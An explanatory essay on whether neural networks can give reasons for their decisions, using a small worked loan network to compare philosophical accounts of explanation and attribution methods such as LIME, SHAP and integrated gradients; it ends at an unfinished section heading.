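# Can systems that learn latent representations give reasons for their decisions?

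## Learned representations, objectives and reasons

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. A programmer chooses the function's general form, and a computer fits the weights to examples. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that banks use such networks to distribute credit and justice systems use them to decide parole. People affected by these decisions want to know why they were made. From a loan officer, they would usually accept an answer like "your debts are too large for your income", which names a consideration. But the network contains only weights and intermediate numbers. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can turn those numbers into that kind of answer, and philosophers disagree about whether the result would count as a reason.

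A network receives an input, such as an image, a sentence or a loan application, as a list of numbers and processes it in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The results form the trained network's latent representation of the input, a new list of numbers that encodes it. Engineers also call these units hidden because they belong to neither the input nor the output. The next layer takes that list as its input, and the last layer produces the output, such as a risk score or the next word of a text. *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter on multi-layer networks, describes the hidden layer as a change of coordinates "learned from data rather than chosen by the practitioner". The new coordinates make the task easier, but they may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

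### A loan network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender asks three yes-or-no questions and codes each answer as 1 or 0: steady income (a), low debt (b), long residence at the present address (c). A network with two hidden units computes

h1 = max(0, a + b − c)

h2 = max(0, b + c − a)

score = 2·h1 + h2

and the lender approves any application that scores 2 or more. The weights are invented, though the arithmetic is the kind that real networks perform. With three yes-or-no inputs there are only eight possible applicants.

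| a (steady income) | b (low debt) | c (long residence) | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | approve |

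The applicant (1,0,1) has a steady income, high debt and a long residence. Here h1 = max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 and h2 = max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so the score is 0 and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant (1,0,0) differs only in having moved more recently, scores 2 and gets the loan. Long residence therefore led to the first applicant's refusal, though one might expect it to help. In other cases it does help, raising the score from 0 for (0,0,0) to 1 for (0,0,1). The effect of steady income also changes sign. It adds 2 points for an applicant with nothing else but subtracts 1 point for an applicant with only a long residence. These changes of sign are a problem for any method that tries to assign each input a share of the score.

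The unit h1 increases with steady income and low debt, decreases with long residence, and never falls below zero. Lenders have no word for that quantity, or for h2. The two units also give the same values to some applicants whom a loan officer would distinguish. The applicants (1,0,1) and (0,0,0) both have the latent representation (0,0), so the network computes the first applicant's score from values that no longer show the steady income or the long residence.

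The max(0, ·) step, known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU, causes much of this. *Neural Networks*, a set of course notes, explains that a ReLU between two layers keeps them from merging into one. Without it, the loan network's layers merge, and 2(a + b − c) + (b + c − a) simplifies to a + 3b − c. Each input then has one fixed weight, and with the threshold still at 2, the lender approves exactly the applicants with low debt, a policy anyone could state.

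The original network's policy can also be summarized in a sentence. It approves anyone with low debt, and anyone with a steady income who has not lived long at their address. But this summary comes from reading all eight rows of the table, and a table for 46 yes-or-no inputs would need about 70 trillion rows. An applicant could still fairly ask why long residence should matter in that way, and nothing in the network explains this.

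### What training rewards

Training adjusts the weights to raise or lower a quantity called the objective. For the lender, the objective might be the squared difference between the score and a target of 2 for past borrowers who repaid and 0 for those who defaulted. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates for each weight how this error would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

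Suppose training has not finished and the weight on h1 in the score is 1.5 instead of 2. The borrower (1,0,0) repaid, so the target is 2. The score is 1.5 and the squared error is 0.25. The error changes with the weight on h1 at a rate of 2 × (1.5 − 2) × 1 = −1, so raising that weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes to 1.6. The error changes with the weight on steady income inside h1 at a rate of 2 × (1.5 − 2) × 1.5 × 1 = −1.5, so that weight goes from 1 to 1.15. The other weights don't change, because b, c and h2 are zero for this borrower. The score is now 1.6 × 1.15 = 1.84 and the error has fallen to about 0.026. Training repeats this step many times over many borrowers. The method of carrying the correction back from the output to the hidden units is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented in *Learning representations by back-propagating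 errors*.

The objective in this example, (score − target)², has no term for the grounds for the score. The same is true of objectives that train a language model to predict the next word or to give answers that people rate highly.

There is a reply to this, and it goes back to 1986. A network that has to predict well will tend to pick up on whatever in the world makes prediction possible, and the abstract of the Rumelhart paper claims that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". So one might hope that good outputs bring recognisable considerations along with them. Sometimes they seem to. Browne and Swift cite a unit in an image network that responded to golf balls, tennis balls and footballs alike, and also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Their verdict in 2020 was that nobody had reliably shown a mapping from latent spaces to human concepts. (One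 suspected obstacle is superposition, the storing of more features than there are units.)

The objective can't be relied on to determine which representations a network learns, because networks with very different representations can satisfy it equally well. For example, a second network can make the same eight decisions as the loan network at the same threshold. Its units are g1 = b and g2 = max(0, a − c), and its score is 2·g1 + 2·g2. The first unit has an ordinary name, low debt. An objective that counts wrong decisions would rate the two networks equally.

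Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a more striking pair of networks. The first came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single image displays everything the network does, and every hidden unit can be drawn as an image too. One of the bred pictures is a skull. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, which it did almost perfectly. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, some units correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth, and varying a single weight can open the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry does not appear until the output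 layer, and varying any one weight garbles the picture.

Kumar and colleagues also tried other axes, in case the trained network's order only showed up there, and still found disorder. It is less clear how far this result generalises, because it comes from toy networks that each draw one picture, and the step to large language models is an analogy. Their behavioural evidence for the analogy includes an old failure of GPT-3, which added up pencils and pens correctly but got the same sum wrong with chickens and ducks. They grant that such signs are harder to find in newer models. The skull example does show that networks with matching outputs can differ internally.

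Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, conclude that, in general, an objective based on performance alone underspecifies the representation. They add that even tidy representations need not be unique. Between −1 and 1, for example, y = |x| and a repeating triangle wave fit the same data perfectly, and both are principled accounts of it, but they differ outside that interval. Internal differences also affect forgetting. When Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on one part of their input range, the tidy networks lost much less of what they had computed elsewhere. They also trained fresh networks with an objective that scored the internal representation directly, and this reduced the forgetting. An objective can therefore shape a network's internal representation, provided someone already has a good representation to copy.

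### The asthma case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) A less accurate model in the same study consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

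Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective. The model's objective was to predict deaths accurately, and using this pattern helped it do so. But the pattern would have been a dangerous reason to send an asthmatic patient home, since such patients are at much higher risk without hospital care.

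The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but someone could find the weight on asthma and change it. Nobody had found the pattern inside the neural networks. The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it because the rules had, and they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients from the study to fit a model whose terms can each be plotted and inspected. It was at least as accurate as the other methods they compared on that dataset. It also learned the asthma pattern, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain that the original study had not recognised.

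The dataset described each patient by 46 features, none of which recorded intensive care. Even a perfect reading of the model would therefore have shown only that asthma lowers the score, and someone who knew how the hospitals worked had to explain why. Whether the pattern counts as a mistake depends on how the model is used. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls it a good model for health insurers that needs repair before anyone bases treatment decisions on it. An insurer needs to know who will die given the care patients actually get, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

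### Three senses of "reason"

Whether asthma was the reason for the low score depends on the sense of "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent based the decision. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened, even if that fact is only a cause.

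In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2021) uses oversleeping to illustrate the difference between explanatory, motivating and normative reasons. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, the oversleeping is an explanatory reason for his absence. It isn't a reason for which he missed the lecture, because he was asleep and wasn't weighing any reasons. If he goes to his doctor because he is constantly oversleeping, he acts in light of the oversleeping, so it is his motivating reason. It would also be a normative reason, one that counts in favour of seeing the doctor, even if he never made the appointment.

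In the pneumonia study, a history of asthma was an explanatory reason for a low risk score. It was also a normative reason for admitting the patient, although a low score counted against admission. In the loan network, long residence explains the refusal of (1,0,1), because without it the score would have been 2. It is less clear whether long residence is also a normative reason for refusing. The pattern may reflect some fact about borrowers, as the asthma rule reflected intensive care, or it may be an accident of the records, and the weights would look the same in either case. Whether a network can have motivating reasons is disputed.

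### Faithful and plausible explanations

People sometimes explain a decision by giving a good reason that was not the one they acted on. The encyclopedia gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but some ministers voted for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. A press release about obesity would give a good reason for the tax but misdescribe why those ministers voted for it.

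Machine learning researchers have their own terms for this gap. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. An explanation can have one property without the other. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation, presumably worse than an explanation nobody believes.

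Suppose the lender writes to the applicant (1,0,1): "Your long residence counted in your favour, but your level of debt outweighed it." The table shows that the first half is false, because long residence lowered this applicant's score from 2 to 0. Someone without the table would probably not notice, since a sensible loan officer might write the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to judge the explanation does not help, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness is also a poor guide to whether it describes the model correctly. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with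 how the model works.

Testing for faithfulness directly is hard too. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two loan networks make the same decisions by different routes, and so do the two skulls, which counts against the assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be strictly faithful, because an explanation loses information by simplifying. They propose asking how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which researchers rely on indirect measures whose results can vary with the task and the model.

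The applicant could do nothing with a printout of the loan network's weights, although it would be entirely faithful. The letter about her debt gives her something to dispute, but it is partly false. She wants an explanation that is both true and usable, and it is not obvious that one exists. That depends on whether a person could state what happens between a network's input and output as a consideration, and whether that statement would be true of the system.

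## What counts as explaining a decision

Philosophers of science have several accounts of explanation, which lead to different answers about the same decision. The refused applicant from the loan network, (1,0,1), has a steady income, high debt and a long residence. The table gives four correct explanations of her refusal.

| Question | Explanation | Kind of account |
|---|---|---|
| Was the refusal to be expected? | The lender approves people with low debt, and people with a steady income and a short residence, and refuses everyone else. She meets neither condition, so the lender refuses her. | Derivation from a law |
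| What would have changed the decision? | Low debt or a short residence, either one on its own. | Difference-making |
| How did the network produce it? | In each hidden unit her steady income and her long residence cancel out. Both units output 0, so the score stays below 2. | Parts and their organisation |
| Why did the lender refuse her but approve her neighbour, who has the same income and debt? | She has lived at her address for a long time, and the neighbour moved in recently. | Contrast |

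### Derivation from a law

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that an explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises must be true, and at least one of them must be a law of nature without which the conclusion would not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates what Hempel meant by a law with two of his examples. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" helps to explain why a particular gas expanded. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true, but it doesn't explain why any member is bald. Hempel thought a deduction from laws gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected.

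The lender's policy resembles the sentence about gases, though it isn't a law of nature, because its weights determine the decision for every possible applicant, including people who never applied.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, apply Hempel's account to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density and agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in clinical use. To explain one classification, they would list every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic. They conclude that neural networks of any size are already explainable, because a longer deduction is harder to understand but no less an explanation.

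Hempel's account has well-known counterexamples. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics. One can also deduce the height from the length of the shadow in the same way, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Wesley Salmon's example is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. One can deduce that he won't become pregnant from the fact that no man who takes them does, but the pills aren't the reason he won't.

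Both problems arise in the loan network. The only long-resident applicant who scores 0 is (1,0,1), so one can deduce a steady income from a score of 0 and a long residence, but the score doesn't explain the income. The lender also refuses everyone with a steady income, high debt and a long residence, so one can deduce the refusal of an applicant with all three. But the lender would have refused her without the income too. If she read this deduction as an explanation, she might think that giving up her job would help. A common diagnosis is that a deduction explains an event only if it also identifies the event's causes.

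### Differences under intervention

James Woodward's account of explanation starts with causes. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) sets out Woodward's conditions for an intervention. It must set the value of X regardless of X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be statistically independent of Y's other causes. Making a flagpole taller lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by some other means doesn't change the pole's height, so the height causes the shadow's length and not the reverse. Similarly, a man who stops taking birth control pills still won't become pregnant, so the pills aren't the cause of his not becoming pregnant.

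An explanation then needs a true generalisation that relates X to Y, together with the actual value of X. The generalisation must also correctly give a different value of Y for at least one other value of X. For an applicant with a steady income and high debt, the loan network's formula reduces to

score = 2 − 2c

where c is 1 for a long residence and 0 for a short one. Her residence is long, so she scores 0. With a short residence she would score 2 and get the loan. Varying her debt instead gives a score of 3b, so low debt would have raised her score to 3. Varying her income gives 1 − a. Without the steady income she would have scored 1, and the lender would still have refused her. Her income therefore helps to explain her score but not the decision.

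These interventions change one entry on the application form and keep the others fixed. Moving house might change other entries too. If she had to leave her job to move, her new application would be (0,0,0), which also scores 0. "You would have got the loan with a shorter residence" is therefore a true explanation of the decision but could be bad advice.

Buijsman notes that software tools for counterfactual explanation usually present a single changed case in which the output differs. Woodward's minimum also requires only one alternative value, but the explanation has to include the generalisation, and it is better when the generalisation covers more cases. The formula 2 − 2c fails for people without a steady income, for whom a long residence can raise the score. A broader generalisation gives everyone with high debt a score of 2 if they have a steady income and a short residence, 1 if they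 have no steady income and a long residence, and 0 otherwise. From this, the applicant can also learn when a long residence would have helped.

### Parts and their organisation

Biologists often explain something by describing its mechanism. To explain how a cell makes a protein, for example, they name the molecules involved and describe what each one does and in what order. Rabiza applies this approach to deep learning in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). A researcher first breaks the system down into parts and operations, then works out which part performs which operation. The researcher can then, optionally, put the parts back together in a model to see whether they produce the behaviour being explained.

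In the loan network, the parts are two hidden units and an output unit. For the refused applicant, h1 adds 1 for her income and subtracts 1 for her residence, while h2 does the reverse. Both are 0, so the output unit receives 0 from each. The second loan network makes the same decisions with different parts. It has one unit for low debt and another, g2, that subtracts residence from income. The explanation from the lender's policy and the account of what would have changed the decision are the same for both networks, and only the description of the parts differs. That difference matters to an engineer who wants to stop a long residence from lowering anyone's score, because the weight to change is in h1 in the first network and in g2 in the second.

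One of Rabiza's examples is a study in which OpenAI researchers sorted the neurons in the first five layers of an image network into families and traced how detectors of simple lines feed into detectors of curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to copy that arrangement, and the resulting curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. This is good evidence that they had understood these parts, since a mistaken account would probably have produced detectors that behaved differently. But the whole network has 22 layers and at least 5 million parameters, and Rabiza concedes that small, local mechanisms may be the best this approach can offer.

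Some philosophers would object that a neural network is mathematics, whereas a mechanism must have physical parts. Rabiza replies that a description of the network is a mechanism sketch, which deliberately leaves out the hardware. The omission seems harmless for the loan decision, since the network would calculate the same score on any working computer.

### Why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Peter Lipton, whom Buijsman quotes, calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Lipton once asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, and the boy replied that he was full. That may explain why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate. David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving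 some information about its causal history, and a foil helps identify which information the questioner wants.

The applicant's neighbour, (1,0,0), has the same income and debt but moved in recently, and the lender approved her. With the neighbour as the foil, the answer is the applicant's long residence. Suppose the applicant also has a sister, (1,1,1), who has the same income and length of residence but low debt, and whom the lender also approved. With the sister as the foil, the answer is the applicant's debt. These answers don't conflict, although someone who heard both without the foils might think they did. A foil who differs from the applicant in several ways narrows the answer less. Compared with an approved applicant who has low debt, a short residence and no steady income, either the debt or the residence would be a correct answer.

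Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), drawing on Lipton, argue in *Explainable AI* that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for every cause, because the explainer only needs to understand the difference between the two cases. This is encouraging for large networks, though the explainer still has to find that difference.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences on how people explain things to each other. He found that most research on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He draws four main findings from the survey:

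- People ask why one event happened instead of another.
- They rarely expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two, and cognitive biases influence the selection.
- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A statistical generalisation alone leaves them dissatisfied unless someone also gives a cause for it.
- An explanation is part of a conversation, so the explainer fits it to what the listener seems to believe already.

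The third finding implies that the applicant would learn little from hearing that people like her often default, and that she would want to know why they do.

These findings describe what people ask for and accept, which is useful to anyone designing explanations, but they don't show that people are right to accept it. If the lender mentions only her debt, it gives her one true cause, as people normally do. But she already knew that debt counts against borrowers, and the lender has left out the cause she would be more likely to dispute, her long residence.

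### Three grades of access

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, distinguishes three ways a person can have access to a system's workings. A system is tractable if it consists of calculations that someone could in principle carry out. It is intelligible if a person can inspect it part by part. It is fathomable if a person can grasp the whole of it at once, or work through every step to a prediction in a reasonable time. In Zerilli's classification, simple linear regression has all three properties. A long list of rules is tractable and intelligible but not fathomable, because it has too many parts to keep in mind together, and deep networks are only tractable.

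In a linear model, each input has a fixed weight, so a person can inspect each input's effect separately. The loan network isn't linear, and the effect of a long residence depends on the other inputs, so no single weight shows it. A person can still understand the network by reading all eight rows of its table. A deep network has the same kind of interactions across thousands or millions of inputs and units, so nobody can write out all the cases.

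A person could not even do the arithmetic by hand. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters according to Rabiza, and it performs roughly one multiplication per parameter to produce a word or part of a word. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 5,500 years to do the same.

A company that published its network's weights would give the public very little explanation. Anyone with enough computing power could rerun a decision and confirm it, and Erasmus and colleagues would count the weights as the main part of a genuine explanation. But an applicant would not learn what role any part of the network played in the result. Zerilli compares this kind of detail to brain scans. If a council bans tall buildings, residents could in principle study scans of the members' brains during the vote, but the two or three considerations that persuaded most members would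 be far more useful to them.

Erasmus and colleagues would say the applicant has an explanation she can't understand. Zerilli would say she has a formal explanation but lacks a semantic one, which would tell her what the parts do. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides think she needs more than the weights.

It is less clear whether the more useful explanation always exists. Zerilli cites the psychologist David Marr, who thought that some phenomena depend on so many simultaneous processes that their "interaction is its own simplest description". If a network is like that, any shorter account will leave out something that matters. Zerilli says that neural networks are in a sense opaque in principle, but his reason is that disentangling the effects of the inputs is practically impossible, and that can change as methods improve. The curve-detector study made part of one deep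 network intelligible by looking at families of neurons instead of single ones.

### Explanations that depend on who asks

The applicant may want to know what to change before she applies again. An engineer may want to know which weight to correct, and a regulator whether the policy treats some group unfairly. Rabiza argues that a description of a mechanism can serve several audiences because it can be more or less detailed. Developers can use the fine detail, while most other people need something simpler. Miller argues that experts in general understand the models best but are poorly placed to tell whether an explanation is useful to a layperson, so the people who built the system may be bad judges of what is simple enough.

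Nearly everyone accepts that much, including Hempel. Pragmatic theories of explanation go further and make the context part of what an explanation is. Bas van Fraassen describes explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context. The context supplies the foils and determines what kind of information is relevant. His example is someone asking why an electrical conductor is warped. The questioner might want to know what bent it, or what purpose the shape serves in a power station. Similarly, someone who asks why the network uses length of residence might want to hear about the training data or about the lender's business.

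*Notes to Scientific Explanation* (Woodward and Ross, 2021) suggests that a pragmatic theory is thoroughgoing if it holds that an explanation still depends on context after someone has made the context explicit. The loan network does not support such a strong theory. The applicant's question is vague until she specifies her neighbour as the comparison. The network's weights then determine the answer, which is the same whether she or the regulator asks.

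Van Fraassen tries to support a stronger claim with a story about a tower whose builder wanted it to cast a shadow of a certain length. The shadow seems to explain the tower's height, whereas in the flagpole example the height explains the shadow. But the builder's wish came before the tower and caused its height. The story shows that a listener may be interested in a different cause, but it gives no reason to think that the direction of causation depends on anyone's interests.

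If a good explanation is one that suits the listener, a false explanation could count as good. For example, the lender's partly false letter might have satisfied the applicant.

Researchers can accept false explanations too. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that many methods for interpreting neural networks, including some causal ones, can produce similarly plausible artefacts.

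This is a serious objection to any theory that judges an explanation only by whether it satisfies the listener. It doesn't apply to van Fraassen's theory, which requires an answer to be true as well as relevant. The best reply is to let the listener's interests determine which question to answer, and to judge whether the answer is correct by its faithfulness to the network. However well the letter suits her, it is incorrect because it isn't faithful to the network.

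Someone still has to check that an explanation is faithful. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whose argument Buijsman discusses, worry that this leads to an infinite regress. If a tool explains an opaque network, people need a reason to trust the tool, then a reason to trust whatever they used to check it, and so on. Buijsman replies that some kinds of explanation avoid this regress. A counterfactual tool, for instance, can correctly identify a small change to the input that changes the output. Anyone with access to the network could confirm the claim about the applicant's residence by rerunning the network with that entry changed.

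Zerilli requires an explanation to be brief and to predict the system's outputs for new inputs much better than chance, but not to match the internal process. He considers a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, which correlate with race in most datasets, but never receives race itself. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. On Woodward's account, race would not explain the model's score, because changing a prisoner's race while keeping the recorded history and age fixed would leave the score the same. An explanation that cited race might still alert a regulator to a real disparity, provided nobody took it for a description of how the model calculates scores.

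The two loan networks show the limits of this test. A description of the second network, which has a separate unit for low debt, correctly predicts every decision the first one makes, so the applicant could use it to work out what would have got her the loan. But it misdescribes the first network's calculation. That network has no unit for low debt, and an engineer who trusted the description would look for one. To find the error, someone would have to examine or alter the hidden units, as researchers do when they test for causal abstraction, a match between a simplified account and a network's internal steps.

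## Attributing a decision to its inputs

Anyone who can run a network can learn a good deal about it by changing the input and recording how the output changes, without examining its hidden units. Attribution methods build on this idea by scoring each input's contribution to one particular output. The refused applicant, (1,0,1), might reasonably want such a score for each of her three answers.

A contribution needs a baseline, an input to compare hers with. The simplest is a blank form, (0,0,0), which also scores 0. Both forms have a 0 for low debt, so they differ only in income and residence. With high debt throughout, the loan network gives these scores:

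| | Short residence | Long residence |
|---|---|---|
| No steady income | 0 | 1 |
| Steady income | 2 | 0 |

Deleting the steady income from her form raises her score from 0 to 1, so by this test her income counted against her. Deleting the long residence raises it to 2. But adding either entry to a blank form also raises the score, by 2 points for income and 1 for residence. The two inputs interact, so the effect of each depends on the value of the other. An attribution method has to reduce a table like this to one number per input, and several ways of doing that are defensible.

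### Fitting a simpler model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The program makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random parts of it, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

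Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the original model's output for the copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original input. A limit on the number of terms in g keeps it readable. The coefficients of g are the attribution.

For this applicant, the program can make only the four copies in the table. No linear model fits all four scores, so the coefficients depend on how the program weights the copies. With equal weights, the coefficient is +0.5 for income and −0.5 for residence. If each deleted entry halves a copy's weight, the coefficients are 0 for income and −1 for residence. If each deletion cuts the weight to a tenth, they are about −0.73 and −1.73. Income changes from counting in her favor to counting against her, although the network stays the same.

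Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation in such cases, where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and telling the user. LIME can still be useful where the fit is good. One of their classifiers separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new examples. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not show that the classifier relied on such words.

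### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The players are the inputs and the payoff is the output. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, the Shapley value of input i among n inputs is

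φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average change an input makes when someone adds the inputs one at a time, over every order of adding them.

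With the blank form as the baseline, low debt adds nothing in any order, so only the order of income and residence matters. If income goes first, it adds 2 points and residence then removes 2. If residence goes first, it adds 1 point and income then removes 1. The average for income is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5, and for residence (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5. The attributions add up to 0, the difference between her score and the blank form's.

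Lundberg and Lee argue for this average with a uniqueness theorem. They ask for three properties:

- The attributions, added to a base value, must equal the output (local accuracy).
- An input that is missing from the original must get 0 (missingness).
- If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall (consistency).

Among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem takes v as given, however, and someone has to decide how to represent an absent input. The blank form sets it to 0. A common alternative replaces absent inputs with those of other applicants and averages the outputs. If all eight possible applicants are equally likely, the average score is 1.875, and the applicant's Shapley values are 0 for income, −1.25 for debt and −0.625 for residence. Debt now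 contributes the most to her refusal, although its contribution was zero when measured against the blank form.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish two ways to do the averaging. The interventional version draws the absent values without regard to the present ones, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that share the present values. The versions agree when the inputs are statistically independent, as they are among the eight equally likely applicants. When the inputs are dependent, as they usually are in real loan files, the conditional version can credit an input that the network doesn't use, because that input carries information about another one that the network does use.

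Exact Shapley values are also slow to compute. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes, the calculation covers every subset of the inputs and is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead samples some of the subsets and fits a linear model to them, as LIME does. It weights the subsets so that the model's coefficients approach the Shapley values.

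*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which the one relevant input gets a SHAP score of 0 while the others get nonzero scores. The applicant's income is a milder case, since it gets 0 when she is compared with the average applicant, although deleting it changes her score. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such failures to the usual choice of v rather than to the Shapley formula, and proposes a different v based on logic. The choice of v seems the right place to look, since the formula only averages the numbers that v supplies.

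### Adding up gradients

Image networks have tens of thousands of inputs, which makes methods based on subsets slow. Gradients take much less computation. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each input, and backpropagation, which is also used in training, can calculate all these rates in one pass. But a gradient only describes the function at one point, and the function may be flat there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so x would get no credit for the rise.

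Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

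Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, such as the blank form. Income and residence rise together along the line from the blank form at (0,0,0) to the applicant at (1,0,1), so a + b − c and b + c − a both stay at exactly 0, where the ReLU bends and has no single slope. Software libraries commonly set the slope there to 0, which gives all her inputs an attribution of 0. A slope of 1 would give income +1 and residence −1, and a slope of one half would reproduce the Shapley values. This result depends on the network being tiny and having whole-number weights, but it shows that a software convention can determine the attributions.

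Other baselines avoid the bend. An applicant with low debt, no steady income and a short residence, (0,1,0), scores 3. With her form as the baseline, the attributions are +1 for income, −3 for debt and −1 for residence, which add up to the difference in score, −3. The Shapley values with the same baseline are +0.5, −2.5 and −1.

These last two results differ even though the baseline is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example, the function min(x₁, x₂) with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so raising x₂ would not change the minimum. Shapley values give each input one half, because changing either one alone from its baseline value leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat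 subjective".

### The nearest approved application

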